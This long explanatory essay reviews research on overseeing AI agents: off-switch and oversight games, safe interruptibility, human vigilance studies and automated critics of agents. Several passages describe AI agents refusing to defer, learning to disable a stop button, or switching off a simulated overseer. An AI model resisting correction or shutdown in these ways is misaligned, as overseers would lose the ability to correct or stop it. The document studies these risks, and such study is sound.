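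Neth also points out that deferring to an overseer is different from learning what the overseer thinks. Learning the overseer's opinion never hurts an agent that is free to decide for itself, but having to comply does hurt it in the example with a loss of 20 and an overseer who errs 10% of the time. There, a refusal raises the probability that the action is bad from 2% to about 16%. Going ahead would still be worth about 5 on average, so an agent free to decide would go ahead anyway.

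The Off-Switch Game was attractive because an agent that always defers doesn't need an exact description of what people want. Neth argues that once overseers can err, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and those are presumably just as hard for designers to get right. In an example he borrows, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange, and an agent confident enough that people would approve might carry it out without asking. High stakes make deferring the better choice again only if the agent recognises them, and an agent that estimates the loss at 20 when it is really 2,000 will act alone.

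Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading, so such an agent might not want to listen to its overseer. He doesn't estimate how often real agents would refuse to defer, but he argues that a single refusal could do irreversible harm. The three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

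### Learning when to ask

The Off-Switch Game has one decision, but an agent on a 40-step job has to decide repeatedly whether to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this longer problem. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent work in which forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends entirely on the agent choosing to pause.

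An agent that benefits from acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off if two conditions hold. The first is that a single shared quantity tracks what each player gains by changing its own behaviour, a structure called a potential game. The second, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human does not benefit simply from being asked more often. The easiest way to meet both is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, so that whatever benefits one also benefits the other.

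The guarantee weakens if the agent's interests differ from the human's. If the agent's value for an outcome can differ from the human's by up to 5 points, the agent's preference for acting guarantees a benefit to the human only if the agent expects to gain more than 10 points. The designer still has to specify rewards that closely match the human's interests, which is much of the original problem.

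Overman and Bayati tested the idea on a grid, where they put lava across an efficient route the agent had already learned. The penalty was 50 points for entering the lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. With training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and asking and overseeing fell from about half the steps to 28%.

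Another test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tools such as email, payments or a smart lock, often with incomplete instructions. Two versions of a language model learned to play the agent and the human overseer. On scenarios not used in training, the agent asked the overseer at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. That is close to ideal, but the experimenters had built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe next step. Because a language model played the overseer, the test also can't show whether a tired engineer would respond well to the requests.

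A request can help the overseer only if the agent asks selectively. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both players private information in a similar game. The human uses the agent's request to revise their beliefs before correcting the action if the request is a credible signal, and otherwise relies on their earlier beliefs.

### What overrides teach a learning agent

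Overriding an agent that learns from experience may change how it behaves later. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in to keep it dry. Suppose fetching earns the robot 10 points, sorting earns 6, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. If rain interrupts half the trips, going outside earns 5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the person did not intend.

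*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement of the work by the research institute MIRI, describes a worse result, in which the agent learns to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is safe interruptibility, which *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains as a requirement that, in the long run, the agent learns an equally good way of behaving whether or not people interrupt it during training. The warehouse robot would keep fetching boxes whether or not the interruptions ended.

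Some common learning methods already meet this requirement. In Q-learning, the agent rates each action by assuming that it will make the best available choice afterwards, so a forced stop on the next step doesn't lower its rating of going outside. Sarsa, another method, rates each action using the one that actually comes next, so the stop does lower that rating. MIRI reports that Sarsa can easily be modified to avoid this.

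In the Off-Switch Game, the agent defers because an override is evidence that its action was bad, whereas a safely interruptible agent learns to behave as if it would not be overridden again. This prevents needless overrides from reducing its discretion, but it also prevents the agent from learning from justified ones. If the warehouse robot should stay inside when it rains, someone has to carry it in every time or change its rewards.

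Whether an agent yields may also depend on how the overseer intervenes. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a learner (the "child") that can disable its overseer (the "mother"). When the child's own reward was high and the mother's interventions stopped it from collecting that reward, it frequently switched her off in all five training runs of each version. When she corrected its action instead, the probability that it switched her off was close to zero. The simulated world is very small, but the incentive is easy to follow, since a correction may leave the agent with something to gain, while a stop takes away everything it would have earned.

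### Authority and initiative in human organisations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot in their game to a company's employee, except that the robot has no interests of its own. Economists have studied how a superior's power to overrule affects employees, who do have their own interests.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority often lacks the information to use it, and then approves what a better-informed subordinate proposes. In their model, both put effort into finding out which projects are good. The superior's favourite goes ahead if the superior finds out, and the subordinate's goes ahead if only the subordinate does. The subordinate's effort therefore matters only when the superior doesn't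 find out.

In a simple version with invented numbers, the subordinate gains 1 from getting their favourite project and nothing otherwise, and the effort of becoming informed with probability s subtracts s²/2. If the superior is informed with probability E, the subordinate does best by setting s at 1 − E. When the superior is informed 20% of the time, the subordinate is informed 80% of the time, and at least one of them knows enough to choose well in 84% of cases. If the superior takes a closer interest and is informed 60% of the time, they get their own way more often, but the subordinate is informed only 40% of the time, and the share of cases in which at least one of them knows enough to choose well falls to 76%.

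A superior's promise not to overrule a subordinate is hard to believe if the superior has the time and information to do so. The superior may therefore benefit from being too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgent decisions and a reputation for leaving people alone among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority.

The subordinate in this model considers only whether effort is worthwhile. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, tested whether people also react to being distrusted. In the experiment, an agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who started with none. The experimenters doubled whatever the agent gave. Before the transfer, the principal could leave the agent free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. Agents stated what they would give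 in each case. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if not, so a principal who expected selfishness should always impose the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer if left free | Average transfer if controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Imposing a minimum made the least generous agents give more, but many others gave less than they would have given freely. A principal who imposed a minimum of 10 received 35 points on average, compared with 46 without it. A minimum of 20 made selfish agents give enough more to offset most of the loss. Most principals seem to have expected this, since only about 29% imposed the minimum of 10. When the experimenters set the minimum, agents did not hold back in the same way, which suggests that they were reacting to the principal's choice to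 control them.

The effect may be smaller than these figures. *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment with the two lower minimums and mostly found hidden costs too small to cancel the benefits of control. An override also differs from a minimum set in advance because it responds to something the agent is doing. A trainee whose supervisor takes over after a dangerous cut has less reason to feel distrusted than one whose supervisor takes over every time.

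### Should a confident agent give way?

The models calculate the value of deferring, but people also disagree about whether an overseer has the right to step in. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thinks that if a person is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time for a warning, others may seize the person and turn them back. This doesn't really infringe the person's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is merely risky, Mill allows only a warning, because only the person crossing can judge whether the risk is worth taking. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

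Mill's demand for certainty is far stricter than the cost threshold, under which the engineer should stop a deletion that is 99% likely to be harmless. But Mill's walker risks only his own life, while the migration agent risks the company's records and a trainee surgeon risks the patient's life. Mill thought society may restrain people to prevent harm to others, so his demand for certainty doesn't rule out overriding an agent that takes risks on someone else's behalf. The warning he preferred is still useful, because an agent that knows the engineer's concern may be able to resolve it without an override.

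*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its AI model, Claude. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that the humans are wrong. Claude may object openly and may refuse to take an active part in something it finds morally abhorrent, but it may not resist correction by lying or sabotage.

The argument is that training is imperfect and could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken beliefs that neither the model nor its developer has noticed. People cannot yet check reliably for such flaws, and a model that has one might be just as confident as a model that doesn't. Suppose an agent in the first version of the Off-Switch example believes that 2% of its actions are bad, when the true figure is 20%. It would calculate that it should ignore any overseer who errs more than 4% of the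 time, when it should actually defer to anyone who errs less than 33% of the time. The agent would therefore wrongly resist every overseer with an error rate between 4% and 33%, and rechecking its arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

An agent that always accepts correction will sometimes let its overseer cause harm even though the agent was right. If agents improve faster than their overseers, this will happen in a growing share of their disagreements. The Off-Switch Game also gives stopping a value of zero, which is too high when the agent is halfway through a migration. Anthropic accepts that its policy has drawbacks and that they might not be small. The case for the policy should weaken as people get better at verifying what a model values and knows. However, an agent's view that it has earned more freedom is as open to doubt as the rest of its judgement, so the overseers have to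 decide whether to relax the policy.

Other critics think the constitution leaves the model too much independence. A contributor to the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports the view that a model trained only to follow instructions would be safer, because a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it should subvert human control for the greater good. By contrast, *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does what it is told may be unsafe, but adds that machines can be wrong too and that people should sometimes reject a machine's refusal.

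An agent can refuse an instruction without preventing an override. If it declines to delete "customers_old", the engineer can still inspect the table and delete it by hand. If it disables the stop command, the engineer can no longer correct that decision or any later one. When the engineer tells it to stop at a bad moment, the agent can warn that orders will be lost and suggest a safer point to stop. If the engineer repeats the command, or there is no time for a warning, Anthropic's argument implies that the agent should stop anyway.

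## Experiments with human overseers

Even if an agent always stops when told to, someone has to tell it in time. Theorists describe the overseer by an error rate or an alarm level, while experimenters have measured what people actually do. Most of these experiments involve jobs much older than supervising AI agents, such as screening luggage or sitting behind the wheel of an automated car. Those jobs also require a person to do nothing for long stretches and then act quickly.

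### Missing what is rare

An overseer first has to notice that something is wrong. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it gets worse as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These figures come from *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), which found that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. A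 migration agent that fails once in 1,000 runs (0.1%) is in the range where players missed most of the items.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they want more evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions, separates these explanations by comparing misses with false alarms. If people only want more evidence, they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

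*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded far more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

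Demanding more evidence when failures are rare is a mistake only when people ignore the stakes. In the earlier example, 1% of runs fail, and the stakes justify stopping the agent whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.5%. The engineer should therefore stop it unless the signs are more than about twice as likely in a good run as in a failing one. An engineer who waits for signs of trouble strong enough to outweigh the 1% base rate would let many failures through. In most laboratory searches a miss has no real consequences, so participants have less reason to lower the amount of evidence they demand. Paying them helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

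The meta-analysis also suggests that feedback could make experienced overseers worse. People became more reluctant to report a target when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find. An engineer who sees their migrations succeed week after week gets much the same feedback.

### Why people miss rare targets

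Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often see the target but press the "absent" key out of habit. They had 20 adults each search 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and other objects. Half the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

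| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Among those who could not correct themselves, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rare. Their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, works out to about 3.7 at both rates, so they could still tell a tool from a toy as well as before. Those who could correct themselves used the correction key almost entirely to recover missed tools, and the rise in misses was no longer statistically significant. But with only ten people in each group, a smaller effect could easily have gone undetected.

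The result suggests that an overseer who has just let a bad step through may realise it a moment later. Holding each deletion for a few minutes would therefore give the engineer a chance to correct the mistake. But the participants took less than three seconds per display on average, while radiologists may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hasty key presses explain radiologists' misses.

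Other evidence suggests that many misses happen earlier. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, review eye-tracking studies in which people often never looked directly at the rare target they missed. People cannot correct a miss if they never saw the target. In their experiment, 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the prevalence effect.

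That would suggest reducing boredom rather than adjusting how much evidence people demand. But the researchers could not assign people to daydream, so something else, such as fatigue, may have caused both the mind wandering and the misses. Mind wandering also made people slower to answer "absent", whereas rare targets made them faster, so mind wandering cannot fully explain the misses.

Simple remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly not worked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed to remove it, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Studies have found mixed results on whether a second searcher helps.

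Planting known targets worked better. In the first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, many or all containing a T, led the students to find more of the Ts in the original 250 without raising more false alarms. Later experiments showed that the benefit comes from directing people's eyes towards things that look like the planted targets, so it barely extends to targets that look different. A company could plant harmless but suspicious deletions in its migrations, though that might not help the engineer notice a table with half its rows missing. Planting targets may also be no better than other safeguards. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases into breast screening did not find more cancers than having two people read each scan.

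### Watching reliable automation

Unlike a luggage screener, who has to judge every bag, someone overseeing a competent agent can leave most of the judging to the agent and do other work, which makes its failures harder to catch. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator in two experiments. In the first, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any it missed.

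The automation caught the same share of faults throughout for some participants, and switched between more and less reliable every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation detected roughly a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose automation varied. In the second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

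The participants were therefore able to watch a display for half an hour, but they moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. This is sensible as long as the automation works. An engineer who answers email while the agent migrates the database makes the same choice, and the time saved by not watching is much of the reason for using the agent. An agent that sometimes performed noticeably worse would keep the engineer alert, but nobody would build one for that purpose.

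These figures don't transfer directly to AI agents. Even the more reliable version of the automation missed about one fault in eight, so participants saw failures far more often than an engineer would with an agent that fails once in 100 migrations. The prevalence experiments suggest that people would be worse at detecting failures in an agent that rarely fails, but participants in them had no automated partner and no other tasks to do.

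### Taking over a car

A person who has noticed a problem still needs time to respond. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which a driver had to take control back from an automated car. The mean of the 520 average take-over times in those studies was about 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 75 metres in that time.

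Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration warned them, and when they had faced a takeover earlier in the experiment. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at another task. In situations where the average takeover time was longer, times also varied more. This affects the latest useful moment, because many drivers will take over too late if a designer allows only the average time.

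Most drivers in these experiments get a warning to take over, but the engineer watching a migration usually gets none when a coding agent is about to delete the wrong table. The engineer therefore has to spend extra time deciding that an override is needed before starting to carry it out.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues describe three test-track experiments for the carmaker Volvo. In total, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead very reliably. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automated car would not avoid the obstacle, so the driver had to.

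Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers explicitly told them about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 40%.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. That expectation is hard to correct in time. A good automated system may brake later than a nervous driver would, so the driver learns little from the first second without braking. By the time the car has clearly failed to brake when it should, it may be too late to intervene. Waiting for more evidence can be right at a safe distance, but it is disastrous close to the obstacle.

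To be ready to act, the overseer therefore has to do more than watch: they must predict what the agent is about to do, recognise that it will not correct itself, and have decided in advance when to stop trusting it. A system that tracks a driver's eyes cannot check any of these. In the migration, the engineer could decide beforehand that no table with "customers" in its name may be deleted until someone has counted its rows. At step 23, the engineer would then only have to notice the name and apply the rule.

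### Stepping in when nothing was wrong

Air traffic controllers often intervene early, telling one aircraft to turn or change height when two seem likely to pass too close together. Shayne Loft, Scott Bolland and colleagues (2009), in *A Theory and Model of Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control*, showed controllers pairs of aircraft and asked whether they would step in. The answers fitted a model in which controllers add a safety margin to the required separation. Controllers who do this will redirect some aircraft that would have stayed far enough apart anyway.

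The margin allows for uncertainty about where each aircraft will go, but it also reflects a preference for safety over accuracy. When the experimenters changed the instructions about how cautious to be, the margins changed in the expected direction. The cost threshold easily justifies this caution, since a slight turn wastes little and a collision could kill hundreds of people. A needless turn matters more when the sector is busy, because giving the instruction takes time that the controller may need for another pair of aircraft.

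Controllers and luggage searchers both deal with rare dangers, but they lean in opposite directions. Their stakes, training and tasks differ. The experimenters asked controllers about each pair of aircraft, so nobody had to notice the pair unprompted. This resembles step-by-step approval, where an engineer asked directly about a deletion may well refuse it to be on the safe side. The luggage searchers also had to give an answer for every picture, but they had to look for a hidden danger, while a controller can see both aircraft and only has to judge their paths.

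Other experiments show that people can become too quick to see problems as real problems become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people sorted borderline items, one at a time, into categories. When one category became rare and participants got no feedback, they began to put more doubtful items into it. With feedback, they became more reluctant to use it. An overseer who reviews an improving agent without learning how its runs turn out might therefore start objecting to steps that would once have seemed fine. In visual search, however, removing feedback mostly eliminated the reluctance to report rare targets but didn't reliably make people too quick to report them.

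Feedback can also make people overcorrect. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues cite, exaggerated reports of how many cancers people had missed made them too ready to see cancer. A company that reviews every late override but no needless ones could similarly make its engineers too ready to override.

### Choosing when to check an AI agent

If people are bad at noticing problems and slow to respond, a designer can schedule when they check instead of requiring their constant attention. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should pause during a long task and ask the user to confirm its work so far.

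Researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs such as booking travel and editing images. The users mostly checked the result at the end, and if it was wrong, they inspected each step from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They told the agent how to fix it, and the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of the systems let users take control at any time, but six people said they were still unsure when to look.

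In three trials of the cooking game *Overcooked*, participants saw that something had gone wrong but failed to find the first mistake. They had expected the agent to correct itself later because it had carried on. The drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's track had assumed much the same about their car.

The researchers' model finds the schedule that takes the least time. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds up:

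- the time to confirm the work;
- the expected time to find the first mistake, if there is one;
- the expected time for the agent to redo the work from that mistake onwards;
- the expected time for the rest of the task.

The model treats every step after a mistake as wrong until someone fixes the mistake. It works backwards from the end of the task, where the user always checks, to find the best next checkpoint from every earlier step.

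If mistakes are rare and all the steps are alike, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

√(2 × confirmation time / (error rate × (inspection time + redo time))),

where the error rate, inspection time and redo time are all per step. Suppose confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing a step takes 20. If the agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, the user should check about every nine steps. Making the agent 100 times more reliable would put the checks ten times further apart.

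The formula is limited because it considers only time. In the migration, where the agent goes wrong at about one step in 4,000, the formula's best spacing between checks is 57 steps. The job has only 40 steps, so the engineer would check once, at the end, after the customer list had been deleted. The model counts a mistake as extra minutes of work, which is reasonable for an error in a shopping basket but not for an irreversible deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other losses to the model and making checks mandatory before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

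In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents in three kinds of task. Each person did each kind twice, once with checks during the task and once with a single check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Accuracy per step | Chance of a faultless run | Time saved by checking during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping basket | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 17% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 32% | 7% |
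| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 31% | 16% |

On average, checking during the task cut completion time by 13.5%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time than a check at the end, because the user had fewer steps to think about.

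The participants' sense of when to check the agent did not match its reliability. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although the agent's accuracy per step was lowest on shopping tasks. Some were frustrated when the agent failed at something they thought was so simple.

The experiment gives good evidence that, with an unreliable agent, checking during a task beats checking only at the end. It does not show that the model's schedule beats a simpler one, such as a check every four steps, because the researchers compared those only in simulations. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look carefully. The prevalence experiments suggest that people would check less well after confirming 500 good runs in a row.

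### When people step in of their own accord

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) let people decide when to intervene. They recorded 20 participants doing 20 tasks each on real websites with an AI agent, and called the 400 recordings CowCorpus. Half the tasks were standard ones, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for up to $2,000, and the participants chose the rest. Participants could pause the agent, act in its place and hand control back.

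On the standard tasks, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves. On tasks they had chosen, they took 0.9 of 7. They stepped in to fix mistakes, to get the agent out of a loop or to handle parts of a website it could not use. Sometimes they only realised what they wanted when they saw the agent doing something else, as when they had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand. Such an intervention doesn't mean the agent was incompetent. Some people stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly if they feared a mistake they could not undo.

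The researchers grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late they did it and whether they gave control back:

- *Hands-off* users let the agent run and hardly ever intervened.
- *Hands-on* users intervened often, fairly late in the task, and took turns with the agent.
- *Collaborative* users stepped in earlier and briefly, then nearly always handed control back.
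- *Takeover* users intervened seldom and late, and usually finished the task themselves.

These styles show that one policy for requesting attention would not suit everyone. But the researchers set the grouping program to find four groups, and with 20 people, each group is small. The recordings also cannot show which style worked best, because a hands-off user may have had an agent that was doing well or may have missed its mistakes.

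Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. Their Perfect Timing Score gives full marks for predicting an intervention at exactly the right step and deducts marks for earlier false alarms, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from that step. Asking at every step scored 0.151 and never asking scored zero. The best trained model scored 0.303, barely ahead of the 0.293 scored by Claude 4 Sonnet, the best commercial model they tried without extra training.

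The paper's headline gain of 61 to 63 percentage points in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares the trained models with untrained versions that wrongly predicted an intervention or gave another wrong answer at most steps. Users stepped in at only about one step in seven, so a program that never predicts an intervention is right 85.3% of the time, and the best trained model matched that figure exactly. The test also contained only about 37 steps at which a user intervened, so small differences between models mean little.

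Even a model with a perfect score would only reproduce what the users did. It would learn that the agent should continue where a user missed a mistake and ask where a user stopped a sound action. That suits an assistant meant to match someone's preferences, but under an overseer, the agent would not ask for help with mistakes the overseer tends to miss.

When the researchers built the predictions into a working agent, 16 users rated it 36.8% better on average than earlier participants had rated the original. Only four of them had used both versions, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to versions. The ratings covered measures such as the sense of control and effort, but not whether the agent asked before a harmful step.

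People also learn whether intervening is worthwhile. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers worked on the same canvas as an AI agent. Watching it work helped them see where to step in, but the agent sometimes misread or undid their edits, which made them reluctant to intervene again. The researchers then built a version that kept track of the user's changes, and 12 designers worked alongside it in about a third of 255 exchanges. The two studies also differed in length and participants, so the better agent may not be the only reason the designers were willing to work alongside it.

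### From an hour in the laboratory to months of use

A person who oversees the same agent every day may go months without seeing a failure, which experimenters can hardly reproduce. Fleck and Mitroff tested each participant for about 80 minutes on 1,400 displays. In 1,000 of those displays, targets appeared at a rate of 2%, which gave 20 rare targets per person. At a rate of one in 1,000, there would have been only one. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues set the rate between 2% and 5%, so conclusions about much more reliable agents require extrapolation.

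The tasks also differ from oversight. Paavola and Moore, in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, point out that standard search experiments use still pictures and trials of about two seconds, while a lifeguard watches a pool continuously. Participants also know what the target looks like, whereas the engineer might see a command that is harmless in most migrations but would ruin this one because of something the agent did 14 steps earlier.

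Overseers could perform either better or worse in laboratory experiments than in real work. Participants who earned $5 for a 15-minute session in the study by Zhou and colleagues lose nothing if a simulated shopping basket contains the wrong item, and might try harder with a real customer database. They also know that they are being studied and that the session will soon end, which could keep them more alert than an engineer on an ordinary workday. The Volvo experiment avoids some of these problems because its drivers sat in a moving car, but the obstacle still appeared after only about half an hour.

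Some changes in overseers take longer to appear than any of these sessions lasted. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described would develop over months, while practice might teach an overseer the particular ways an agent fails. One participant in the checking study compared the agent to a new employee, whose work they would inspect closely at first and less often once it had proved reliable. A 15-minute session cannot show whether that trust would grow at the right pace, or what would happen if an update made the agent worse at a task the overseer had stopped checking.

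The prevalence effect extends beyond students in laboratories. Becker and colleagues cite studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and evidence that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards are rare. Airports can also test screeners during normal work. Many countries require a system that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener it was fictitious as soon as they spot it. The system measures each screener's detection rate over months, with real passengers waiting, but only for the kinds of threat that someone thought to include.

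## Experiments with automated overseers of AI agents

A program can read every step an AI agent takes without lapses in attention. Companies already use automated overseers, such as the classifier that handles permission requests in Claude Code. But these overseers can still do more harm than good. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained one that was good at predicting which runs would fail, but on most of their tests the agents did worse with it than without it.

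Their overseer, which they call a critic, is a small language model that reads an agent's steps and estimates the probability that the run will fail. It normally intervened when the estimate passed 60%, up to three times per run. The researchers tried two kinds of intervention. A *rollback* undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. An *append* let the action stand but added a message with the critic's prediction of failure and advice to reconsider.

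### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

The researchers ran the same tasks with and without the critic, so they could see how a run would have ended if the critic had left it alone. In one pass through 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several sources, an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B had these results:

| | Wrong with the critic | Right with the critic |
|---|---|---|
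| Wrong without it | 35 | 7 |
| Right without it | 11 | 47 |

The critic corrected 7 of the 42 runs that would have failed but caused 11 of the 58 that would have succeeded to fail, so the number of questions the agent got right fell from 58 to 54.

Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those failing runs that it rescues, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. Out of all runs, the critic rescues p × r and spoils (1 − p) × d, so it changes the success rate by

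p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × r > d − p × d. Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, so the critic helps only when

p > d / (r + d).

The formula is the same as the cost threshold, but with losses counted in completed tasks. The share of good runs spoiled, d, replaces C, the loss from a needless override, and the share of failing runs rescued, r, replaces L. In the pass above, r is about 17% and d about 19%, so the threshold is 53%. The agent failed 42% of the time, too rarely for the critic to help.

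A pilot on 50 of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld gave the opposite result. The critic rescued about 12% of the failing runs and spoiled about 56% of the good ones, so the threshold failure rate for intervening was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and its success rate rose by 4.7 percentage points with rollbacks.

The same rates would be ruinous for a competent agent:

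| Out of 1,000 runs | Agent that fails 89% of the time | Agent that fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fail without the critic | 890 | 50 |
| Rescued | 107 | 6 |
| Spoiled | 62 | 532 |
| Succeed with the critic | 155 | 424 |

The competent agent's success rate would fall from 95% to 42%. If the critic rescued 12% of failing runs, it would break even by spoiling about one good run in 160. Even if it rescued every failing run, it could spoil no more than about 5% of the good ones without lowering the success rate.

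A real competent agent would probably lose less than the table suggests. The 56% comes from an agent that succeeded at about one task in nine, so it is based on few successful runs. Some of those successes may also have been luck, and the agent might have failed a second attempt even without a critic. Luck would explain a much smaller share of the successes of an agent that succeeds 95% of the time.

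### An accurate critic that did harm

In the full experiment, Vasudev and colleagues tried rollbacks and appends, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table shows the range of results across these four versions. GAIA tests AI assistants on research and tool use.

| Test | Model | Success without the critic | Change with the critic, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
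| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
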